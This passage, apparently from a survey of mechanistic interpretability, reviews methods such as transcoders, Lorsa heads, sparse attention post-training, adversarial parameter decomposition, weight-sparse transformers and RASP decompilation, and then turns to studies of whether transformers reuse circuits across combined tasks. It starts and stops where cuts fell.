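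Researchers have since combined these parts into complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in which transcoders replace the MLPs and Lorsa heads replace the attention layers. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University trained both. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the pairs of query and key features that explain its attention. These pairs explain why the replacement attends where it does, and the original model's reasons may differ. When He and colleagues made Lorsa use the original QK weights, its unexplained variance rose from 11.3 to 12.4 percent, so the QK circuits it learns on its own are not just copies of the originals.

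### Training attention to be sparse

A different approach is to change the model until its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention edge a gate G_ij that is either open (1) or closed (0):

probability that G_ij = 1 is σ(q_i · k_j)

h_i = Σ_j G_ij · A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit. Unlike an ordinary head, a head with all its gates closed adds nothing to the residual stream, so it does not need an attention sink.

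In GPT-2, 0.22 percent of the edges stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 percent stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo's scores on a range of standard tests also stayed largely the same.

Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters. Across all their tasks, the sparse model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the original's.

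The gates also simplify attribution graphs, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero and researchers can skip it. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. On average, explaining 90 percent of an edge between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. Finding which heads carry a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours.

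On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of the five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries mainly on features for bracketed tokens. Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, who had studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French. But in Claude, the important "opposite" features were in the query, and inhibiting them led the model to suggest synonyms such as "faible". The two models may therefore produce opposites in somewhat different ways.

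The simpler graph describes the model after the additional training, which could have moved computation to other heads. A similar loss shows that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well with very few attention edges, but not that the original model relied on those same edges. One could test this by removing the five heads' edges from "large" in the original GPT-2. If the other heads still produced "small", the sparse model would have kept only one of several routes, and its graph would be too simple to describe the original.

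## Graphs built from the weights

Transcoders and Lorsa heads approximate parts of a model, and sparse post-training changes the model itself, so graphs built with either approach may contain steps that the original network never performs. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weight matrices into parts without changing the network, so the graph's nodes are parts of the weights that the network itself uses to compute.

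### Why decompose the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) objects that a transcoder has a different functional form from the MLP it replaces. It is much wider and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can reach the same outputs by steps the MLP could not carry out. For example, if an MLP uses one general operation to get from any Texan city to Texas, a transcoder with enough features could use a separate feature for each city, or even for each phrase that mentions the city. The transcoder's graph would then show a lookup table that the model does not use.

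Switching to weights does not prevent this by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a counterexample. For every text x, the decomposition has a component θ_x, a small set of weights made up to give the right output on x and declared the only component in use on that text. One last component, declared never in use, makes the components add up to the original weights. All the outputs match and each text needs just one component, but the components contain no information about how the model works. To rule this out, the method also has to test what happens when components that are supposedly not in use remain in the network.

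### How the decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads along the direction V_c and writes along the direction U_c, so it turns an input x into (V_c · x) U_c. The directions of different pieces don't have to be at right angles to each other, unlike the singular directions that Ahmad and colleagues used. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

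A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token position. This causal importance, g, is 1 if removing the piece would change the model's output and 0 if it would not. VPD trains the pieces and this network together to meet four demands:

- The pieces sum to the original weights, with as small a remainder as possible.
- Few pieces are necessary at any one position.
- The output stays the same if one removes the unnecessary pieces in any combination, wholly or partly.
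- Each piece is simple.

A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when V_c · x is positive and another when it is negative. VPD therefore also penalises pieces that are often needed.

To test the third demand, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A necessary piece always keeps its full strength, while an unnecessary one may have any strength. Random ablation draws the values of r_c by chance. Adversarial ablation searches for the values that change the output most.

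The difference can be large. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces each shift a word's score by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them changes nothing, and random masks typically shift the score by only about 0.3 because the effects mostly cancel. But a mask chosen by search can keep the 50 pieces that raise the score and remove the other 50, which raises the score by 5. Training against such masks makes a decomposition much less likely to treat pieces that matter as unnecessary because their effects cancel.

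VPD has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which needed a great deal of compute because each component could span the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a version (SPD) that needs less compute and uses rank-one pieces and random ablation.

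The network that estimates causal importance is itself a transformer. Its layers have about 400 million parameters, calculated from the dimensions in the VPD paper, compared with 28 million in the matrices it helps to explain. Nobody has interpreted this network, so the evidence that a piece is unnecessary on some text comes from the ablations that test that claim.

### Results on a small language model

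Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, including embeddings, that they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average 205 were necessary at each position. The following table shows how well the model predicted text with only some of its weights left. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the full model predicted text equally well.

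| Weights left in the model | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last row corresponds to a model that had barely started training, even though the losses look close. The third demand is also only partly met. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Removing some sets of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore completely changes what the model predicts.

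To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained both for the same goal, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it still performed better when the test differed from the training. A language model rated the two kinds of parts about equally coherent, as long as parts with very low importance weren't counted as active.

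VPD did better on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of pieces, and it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them. (This is fewer than 10,000 because they counted differently.) Transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of their features. The third demand explains the difference. If VPD split the step from city to state into one piece per city, the pieces for Houston and Waco could stay on in a text about Dallas, which would distort the output.

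Even when the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves can differ between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of two VPD runs with different random starting values. Pieces paired with their closest match in the other run had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, for both the reading and the writing directions.

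### Attention spread over several heads

A model stores the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a piece of that matrix can belong to several heads at once. Most of the query and key pieces did. The attention score in a given head is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

s_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i) · (U_c · U_d) · (V_d · x_j)

Here c runs over the query pieces, d runs over the key pieces, and U is the part of a piece that belongs to this head. As before, the formula leaves out the rotation. Unlike the pairs of SAE features in QK attribution, these pairs come from the weights and are the same for every text. Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second of the four layers most closely. It has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which makes 720 possible pairs.

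One pair makes the layer's heads attend to recent tokens. Both pieces are necessary on more than 96 percent of tokens, and they raise the attention score most at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Several heads in this layer share the previous-token behaviour, although one of them looks like a typical previous-token head. These heads mostly read different information from the previous position.

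The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair leads the heads to attend to the last boundary in the text, at a distance that differs from head to head. A head-by-head description would have to list both behaviours several times.

A third case shows how a piece can be active without being necessary. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active in both "she is" and "there is", but it is usually necessary only in phrases like "there is" and "it is", because it pairs with key pieces that respond to "there" and "it". The resulting rule is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

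These results go further towards explaining routing than most of the methods described so far, because both the reason for attending and the heads involved follow from the model's weights. However, Bushnaq and colleagues have examined attention in this detail only within single layers of a small model.

### Two prompts traced through the pieces

To build a graph for a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an edge from piece b to piece c with the weight

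(∂a_c / ∂a_b) · a_b · g_b

where a is a piece's activation, V · x. They block the gradient through all other pieces, so the edge measures only the direct effect. They then search for the smallest set of pieces that still gives the right next word.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The search found six pieces that raise this to 0.895 on their own. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. The graph is easy to read. The same six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

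These six pieces are only part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues let the remaining pieces vary and searched for harmful masks, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They therefore repeated the selection with adversarial ablation, which produced a graph of 150 pieces. Under the same attack, the probability falls only to 0.443. Most of the additional pieces presumably keep other words from becoming the top prediction, an effect that can't be seen when everything outside the graph is switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the full graph.

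They suspect that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, where researchers usually remove everything outside the circuit at once. This would include the 26 heads for the indirect object, which failed when a search chose what to remove. But adversarial masks can exaggerate how much pieces matter. In the example with 100 small pushes, the pieces hardly matter in any normal run, but the search finds a combination that makes them look essential. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that requiring complete robustness would exclude some good explanations, and suggest requiring it only for ablations that someone might realistically perform. It is therefore unclear how many of the 150 pieces a faithful graph needs. Even the large graph does not reproduce the model exactly. Its pieces alone give "her" a probability of 1.000, while the model gives it 0.586.

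The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces and shares 95 of them with the graph for the princess, at the same positions. The shared pieces include those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry femaleness. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six core pieces for the prince, the model output "his". The model thus seems to use male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

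The second task was to close the bracket in "< u , v >". The graph has 158 pieces. Removing two especially important MLP pieces lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing marks, such as ")", more likely. The model apparently retained the information that something was open but lost which mark had opened it. Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention in two consecutive layers. The first layer moves it there partly through the previous-token pair, and this information then helps trigger a query for opening brackets in the next layer. This is Q-composition, and it reuses pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues had already identified on other text.

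### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computational graph, and they apply this criticism to their own graphs. A computational graph specifies how to compute each node from its inputs, so one could calculate the output from the graph alone. An attribution graph only records how much each node contributed to the next on one prompt.

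Two nodes can have identical incoming edges even if one needs both inputs to be active and the other needs only one. Suppose one node computes a + b and another computes ReLU(a + b − 1). If a and b are both 1, all the gradients are 1, and both nodes have two incoming edges of weight 1. But if b drops to 0, the first node outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

The argument applies less strongly to graphs made of transcoder features. With attention fixed, a feature's input is a sum and its threshold is known, so one can calculate whether the "say Austin" feature would switch off without the "Texas" feature. An unpruned graph that includes the thresholds is therefore close to a computational graph of the local replacement model, but not of the original model. The replacement model's predictions of how the original would respond to a change were already inaccurate in size one layer later.

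In VPD, by contrast, the pieces belong to the original network, but the function that connects them is only partly known. For attention scores, the sum over pairs gives this function exactly, up to the softmax. In an MLP, many pieces write to the same neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on their total, so the effect of one piece can depend on all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues report early signs that the pieces interact more simply than they might have, but call this evidence far from definitive.

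An attribution graph is enough for some purposes, such as finding which piece to change to get a different answer on similar prompts. Predicting what the model will do on a new kind of text also requires knowing the functions.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece carries out a step, changing its weights should change that step and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was necessary almost exclusively after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with the direction for the letter "o", and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces.

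Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. They say they picked the task because the model seemed to have separate pieces for it, so the edit shows that such changes are possible but not that they usually work.

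Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit using their targeted version of the method, which decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest in the remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer model, using as inputs two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They then swapped the writing directions of two pieces specific to numpy with those of two specific to pandas. After the swap, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and most other predictions hardly changed.

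Training had not optimised for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the pieces hold separate reading and writing steps that can be recombined. But the researchers tried only these two pairs of pieces, and Vigouroux and Sharkey note that this is an easy case because the model had memorised two short sequences. If a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the targeted method may recover only some of them and leave the rest in the remainder.

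### The problem of scale

Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing the largest language models would require scaling VPD up by several more orders of magnitude. For code in CSS, a language that describes the layout of web pages, their targeted method needed about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS and broke down on everything else. One piece responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so a simple label can omit the context a piece depends on.

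Decomposing the weights using only the chosen inputs also carries a risk, because the pieces can take any form in directions that those inputs never use. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this with the two lines of Python, the pieces reproduced the right answers, but removing any of them disrupted the model on ordinary text. Their method avoids this by also training on general text, where the remainder stays switched on.

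Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report decomposing the activations and weights of Qwen3-8B together. The model is more than a hundred times larger than the VPD model. They tie each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, and consider this joint approach necessary because the same weights could otherwise be decomposed in many ways. But the pieces then depend on estimated features, and uncertainty about such features was one reason for turning to the weights.

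Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. They use rank and frequency as substitutes but do not claim that these are the best ones. If a different measure led to different pieces, the graph of the same model would change.

### Transformers with very few connections

Another option is to train a model whose weights are readable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, it keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and it gradually reduces how many are kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

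They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of attention or the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could solve the task while every other node stayed at its average value. At the same prediction loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

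The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies the type of the mark to the output.

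This graph meets the first three conditions from the first section unusually well. The nodes have clear meanings on this task, ablations support the circuit, and the key explains the attention. Whether it meets the fourth condition is less certain. The main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

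A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly.

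*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model of similar type. Other researchers use sparse models because their circuits are small enough to compare. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained sparse models to predict steps in mathematical proofs.

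With the total number of parameters fixed, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but takes more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient. They could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is still a challenge.

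Their circuits have also passed only a fairly lenient test. It fixes all other nodes at their averages at once, similar to the test that the six pieces for "her" passed before they failed under adversarial ablation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter test.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A sparse model's graph is of limited use if ordinary models work differently. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of model work similarly. Ordinary models of about the same ability also made errors on long nested lists, and mostly the same tokens were hard for both kinds to predict. But shared errors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any model that estimates depth from a diluted signal would fail on long lists, whatever its circuit looks like.

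To link a sparse model more closely to an existing ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges" between the two. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates one model's activations into the other's. The training requires that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and continue in the other with nearly the same result. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

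The bridges show that the ordinary model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that later layers use it, but not that it computes or moves this information through the same few connections as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Their graph of an ordinary model is therefore again a graph of a stand-in.

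Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2's circuits before and after their sparse post-training and found an overlap of 40 to 50 percent across tasks, which is reliably more than chance. Their model started as ordinary GPT-2, and only its attention became sparse. The circuits of a model trained from scratch with almost no connections would probably overlap even less with an ordinary model's.

A purpose-built model can therefore suggest what to look for in an ordinary one, such as a signal that a head averages over the text, but researchers still have to search the ordinary model itself. The purpose-built model may also make the mechanism look simpler than it is in an ordinary model. The ordinary model in the VPD study needed 158 pieces to close one angle bracket, while the sparse model's circuit for square brackets needs only a handful of nodes. These counts are not directly comparable, because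 the tasks and the ways of counting differ, but a sparse model has to work without the overlapping routes that an ordinary model can use.

### Extracting a program

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that a computer can convert into Python code. They divided the residual stream into separate slots, one for each variable, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains. A variable with ten possible values has ten entries, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Because the slots don't overlap, superposition cannot occur, and it is always clear which variable a part of the model reads or writes. During training, the model mixes several options for each choice and gradually narrows the mixture to one.

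The resulting program is a computational graph in the full sense because it runs without the network. Friedman and colleagues obtained such programs for algorithmic problems and a simple task that requires learning from examples in the prompt.

A readable program can still be wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) found counterexamples even for some learned programs that had answered every sampled test correctly. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but could not give the answer, because seven was not among its possible outputs. Such a mistake is easy to understand from the code but much harder to find in an ordinary transformer.

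In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and combining the information there. Their method first translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP. The translation starts with two variables, the token and its position, and creates a new variable for every route by which information can reach a later layer. With 12 heads per layer, this gives 27 variables after one layer, 352 after two and 4,577 after three.

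The translation is exact if one can replace layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation. But it is unreadable, so the method then removes every part that barely affects the output. Where possible, it replaces the remaining matrices with simple instructions, such as "select the positions whose token equals the current one". Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90 percent of inputs.

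On algorithmic tasks, the method often recovered short programs from models that had learned to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Some programs copied a sequence with the induction mechanism, and others tracked brackets by counting them. Unlike a circuit for one template, such a program applies to inputs of any length the model can read. These are the clearest cases so far of readable algorithms in ordinarily trained transformers. But the models are small, the tasks are formal, and the method requires an older position encoding that most current language models don't use.

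The extraction did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms, which would fit the idea that a model without a simple algorithm has to memorise. However, they found that the assumption about layer normalisation tends to hold for the models that generalise. A failed extraction can therefore mean that a model has no simple program, or only that the translation did not suit it.

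## Whether models reuse parts when tasks are combined

When a graph shows no shared parts, or when program extraction fails, the method may have missed compositional structure or the network may not have it. The evidence on whether transformers have such structure is mixed.

### A circuit that applies new rules

The clearest case of reuse comes from a very small model. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a transformer to apply rules that it sees for the first time in the prompt. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and defines functions by example:

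- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The function S gives the colour of the second argument, then the first, then the second again. If A is red and B is blue, the right answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". Colours and functions changed from prompt to prompt, and no test prompt repeated a whole combination from training. The model answered 94 percent of the test prompts correctly.

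The model has an encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer one colour at a time. Each has two layers of eight heads. Working backwards from the output, Tang and colleagues found a circuit that treats the rule as a list of positions. It produces the first colour of the answer as follows:

1. In the definition of S, "pink" attends to D and picks up the information that D comes third in "B S D". Another head fetches the position of S, probably so that the model can work out where D stands relative to it.
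2. In the list of colours, B attends to the B in the question and picks up that it comes third there. "Blue" then attends to B and takes over this position.
3. The decoder attends to the first colour on the right-hand side of the definition, which is "pink", and takes over its position, "third".
4. The output head uses "third" as its query. This matches the key at "blue", so the head copies "blue" into the answer.

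For the next colour, the decoder moves one step along the definition and repeats the last two steps. This graph doesn't depend on which symbols, colours or function the prompt contains, so the same parts handle every new combination. The graph also explains why the output head attends where it does.

To test the circuit, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions of A and B in the information that reaches the output head's keys, while leaving its queries unchanged. The head's attention moved to the wrong colour, as the explanation predicts. Shuffling positions at random did not have this systematic effect. But accuracy fell only to 76 percent, because other heads perform a similar function. Removing any single head made little difference.

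The circuit works only in the "A S B" format. When the function symbol came first ("S A B"), accuracy fell to chance. A second model with more layers, fewer heads per layer and longer answers developed a similar circuit, but nobody knows whether large language models have one.

Tang and colleagues also point out that this mechanism works only when the parts of the answer are in the prompt. For tasks such as addition, they expect the model to use something closer to a dictionary, often stored in the MLPs. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description. It also appears outside arithmetic, so even a dictionary entry can be reused across tasks.

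### Circuits for ten string operations

One can also look for reuse by finding a circuit for each of several related tasks and comparing them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. It learned ten operations, including these:

| Operation | Result for the string A B C |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
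| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |
| Swap | C B A (only the first and last symbols change places) |
| Shift | B C A |

For each operation, they trained a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible (counting each output of an attention layer as a neuron) while preserving the model's output. The mask fixes all other neurons at their average values. Each resulting circuit reproduced the model's outputs well on its own task, scoring at least 0.90 out of 1.

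Mondorf and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of neurons they share by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange the string, scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with each other.

Some overlap would occur by chance. The largest circuit contains 39 percent of the neurons, and two random sets of that size would score

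0.39² / (2 · 0.39 − 0.39²) = 0.24

Smaller random sets would overlap less, so an overlap score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of both circuits. The higher scores for reverse, swap and shift are better evidence of shared parts. But these three circuits performed comparatively poorly on one another's tasks, so circuits can share neurons without being interchangeable.

Running each circuit on the other tasks indicates more directly what it can do. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90 percent of the time, and the echo and swap circuits could also copy. The copy circuit is the smallest and lies largely within the others. These results are consistent with the larger circuits containing a copying part. The copy circuit could not do the other tasks, even repeat, which amounts to copying twice.

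Averages can be misleading here. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for agreement with the full model over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results. Most of the agreement came from symbols that stay in place under both operations.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belongs to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do the echo task, but together they scored 78 percent on it. Combining swap and reverse gave 33 percent on shift. The combination was often worse at tasks that one of its circuits could already do. The reverse circuit scored 96 percent on its own task, but only 45 percent after the swap circuit's neurons were added.

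The 78 percent suggests composition, but part of the gain may come from restoring more of the complete model, which can already do echo. Each circuit is that model with many neurons held at their averages, and combining two circuits lets more neurons vary again. Adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit would show how much of the gain comes from restoration. The losses on other tasks suggest that restoration isn't the whole explanation, but they are also evidence that these circuits can't be combined freely.

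The two verb-agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues compared shared far more of their features. Because the circuits handle two versions of the same grammatical task, the overlap shows that the model reuses a mechanism across sentence structures. It doesn't show that the model combines existing parts to perform new tasks.

### Correct answers without full composition

A model may get new combinations right without building its answers from general parts. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained some small transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese and others to convert them into logical formulas. In the training sentences, a phrase such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". They then tested the models on sentences in which such a phrase modified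 an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

The models had almost perfect scores on sentences like those in training but did much worse on the new ones. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained model for a subnetwork that did better, by removing weights without changing the remaining ones. They used some of the new sentences for the search and the rest for the test. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the entire output was correct:

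| Task | What the phrase modifies | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formula | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Logical formula | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

For indirect objects, the trained model thus contained most of what it needed, but other parts of the network interfered. The search may also have contributed to this result, since the researchers used examples of the new pattern to choose which weights to remove. A circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour would not have revealed this, because the full model fails on about half of the sentences.

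To test whether the subnetwork used grammar, they erased grammatical information from its activations. Their method changes the activations at each layer so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label better than a constant guess would, while preserving other information as much as possible. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they erased all information about where phrases begin and end, but fell much less when they erased it only for phrases that modify indirect objects.

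If the subnetwork had solved these sentences by identifying the modified indirect object, the second erasure should have reduced accuracy to zero as well. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the solution is partly non-compositional. This conclusion depends on their definition, which counts a solution as compositional only if it uses the grammatical features they chose to erase. A model could divide up the sentence in a systematic way that doesn't match those features.

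The researchers also ran the erasure experiment at different stages of training. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy with erasure hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 passes through the data, while its accuracy without erasure kept improving. The model apparently learned the shortcut early and later added a solution that relied more on grammar. Adding examples of relative clauses attached to indirect objects to the training data raised the full model's accuracy by about 40 percent, and most of this gain disappeared when the researchers erased the grammatical information. The model therefore relied more on grammar when the training data contained better evidence.

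### How much data a shared part requires

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much evidence a model needs to learn a shared intermediate step. Suppose a model has learned that Dallas and Houston have the same state capital and the same governor. It could then treat the two cities as interchangeable in questions about their states, so if it knows the answer to another such question for Dallas, it can give the same answer for Houston.

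Two parts of an input are functionally equivalent if, in the training data, they lead to the same answer in at least k shared contexts and never lead to different answers. The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs reachable from a training example by exchanging equivalent parts. A model that learns only from such exchanges has no basis for its answers to inputs outside the coverage.

To isolate this kind of learning, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks with the form

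t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. The first two tokens determine an intermediate value b, and b and the third token determine the answer. The models never saw b. With 50 different tokens and 10,000 examples, they learned unseen combinations faster and more reliably when training offered more shared contexts. Where the training data did not determine the answer, accuracy stayed at chance.

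When the models succeeded, inputs with the same intermediate value b had similar vectors in the middle layers, and patching confirmed that the models used these vectors. Training on final answers alone was therefore enough to create a shared representation of b. But the vectors did not necessarily resemble those of any token in the vocabulary, so a researcher using the logit lens could miss b even though the models compute it.

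For n different tokens, the number of training examples needed to learn all such combinations grows roughly as

N ∝ n^c, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

If two shared contexts are enough, c is 2.25. The measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. For a three-step task, the measured exponent was 2.58, which means about six times as many examples. The exponents did not change noticeably as the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues connect this to a 2024 finding by Yang and colleagues that larger language models are not much better at multi-step questions.

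These results suggest that the same language model could use a shared part for common inputs but not for rare ones. It might route Dallas and Houston through one Texas node but store each answer separately for a small town that rarely appears in its training data. So a graph without a Texas node for that town could be correct. However, random tables lack some regularities of real language. In particular, people use the same fact at different steps of different questions, which might let a model generalise from less data.

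### When an input matters twice

Some tasks make a shared node less likely, however much data there is. For example, the answer to "How far is Dallas from the capital of its state?" depends on Dallas in two ways, because Dallas determines the state and is also one end of the distance. Replacing Dallas with Houston would keep the state the same but change the answer.

Chang and colleagues tested a version of their task in which the second token affects the answer both through b and directly. Two inputs with the same b are interchangeable only if they also have the same second token. The models did much worse on this version, even when trained on nearly all the possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96 percent accuracy on unseen combinations but still had no shared vector for b. Its vectors formed clear groups only when the researchers sorted them by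 both b and the second token.

In the example, the model has one representation for "Texas, reached from Dallas" and another for "Texas, reached from Houston". A graph with two nodes would describe the model correctly, although a person would solve the task with one representation of Texas. Methods that look for a single Texas direction would probably find nothing.

Training the models to write out b before the answer helped only partly. On the three-step task, writing out the intermediate values lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so the model needed much less data. But when a token mattered twice, the vectors for b still depended on that token, and the models did not generalise perfectly.

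### Knowing both facts without combining them

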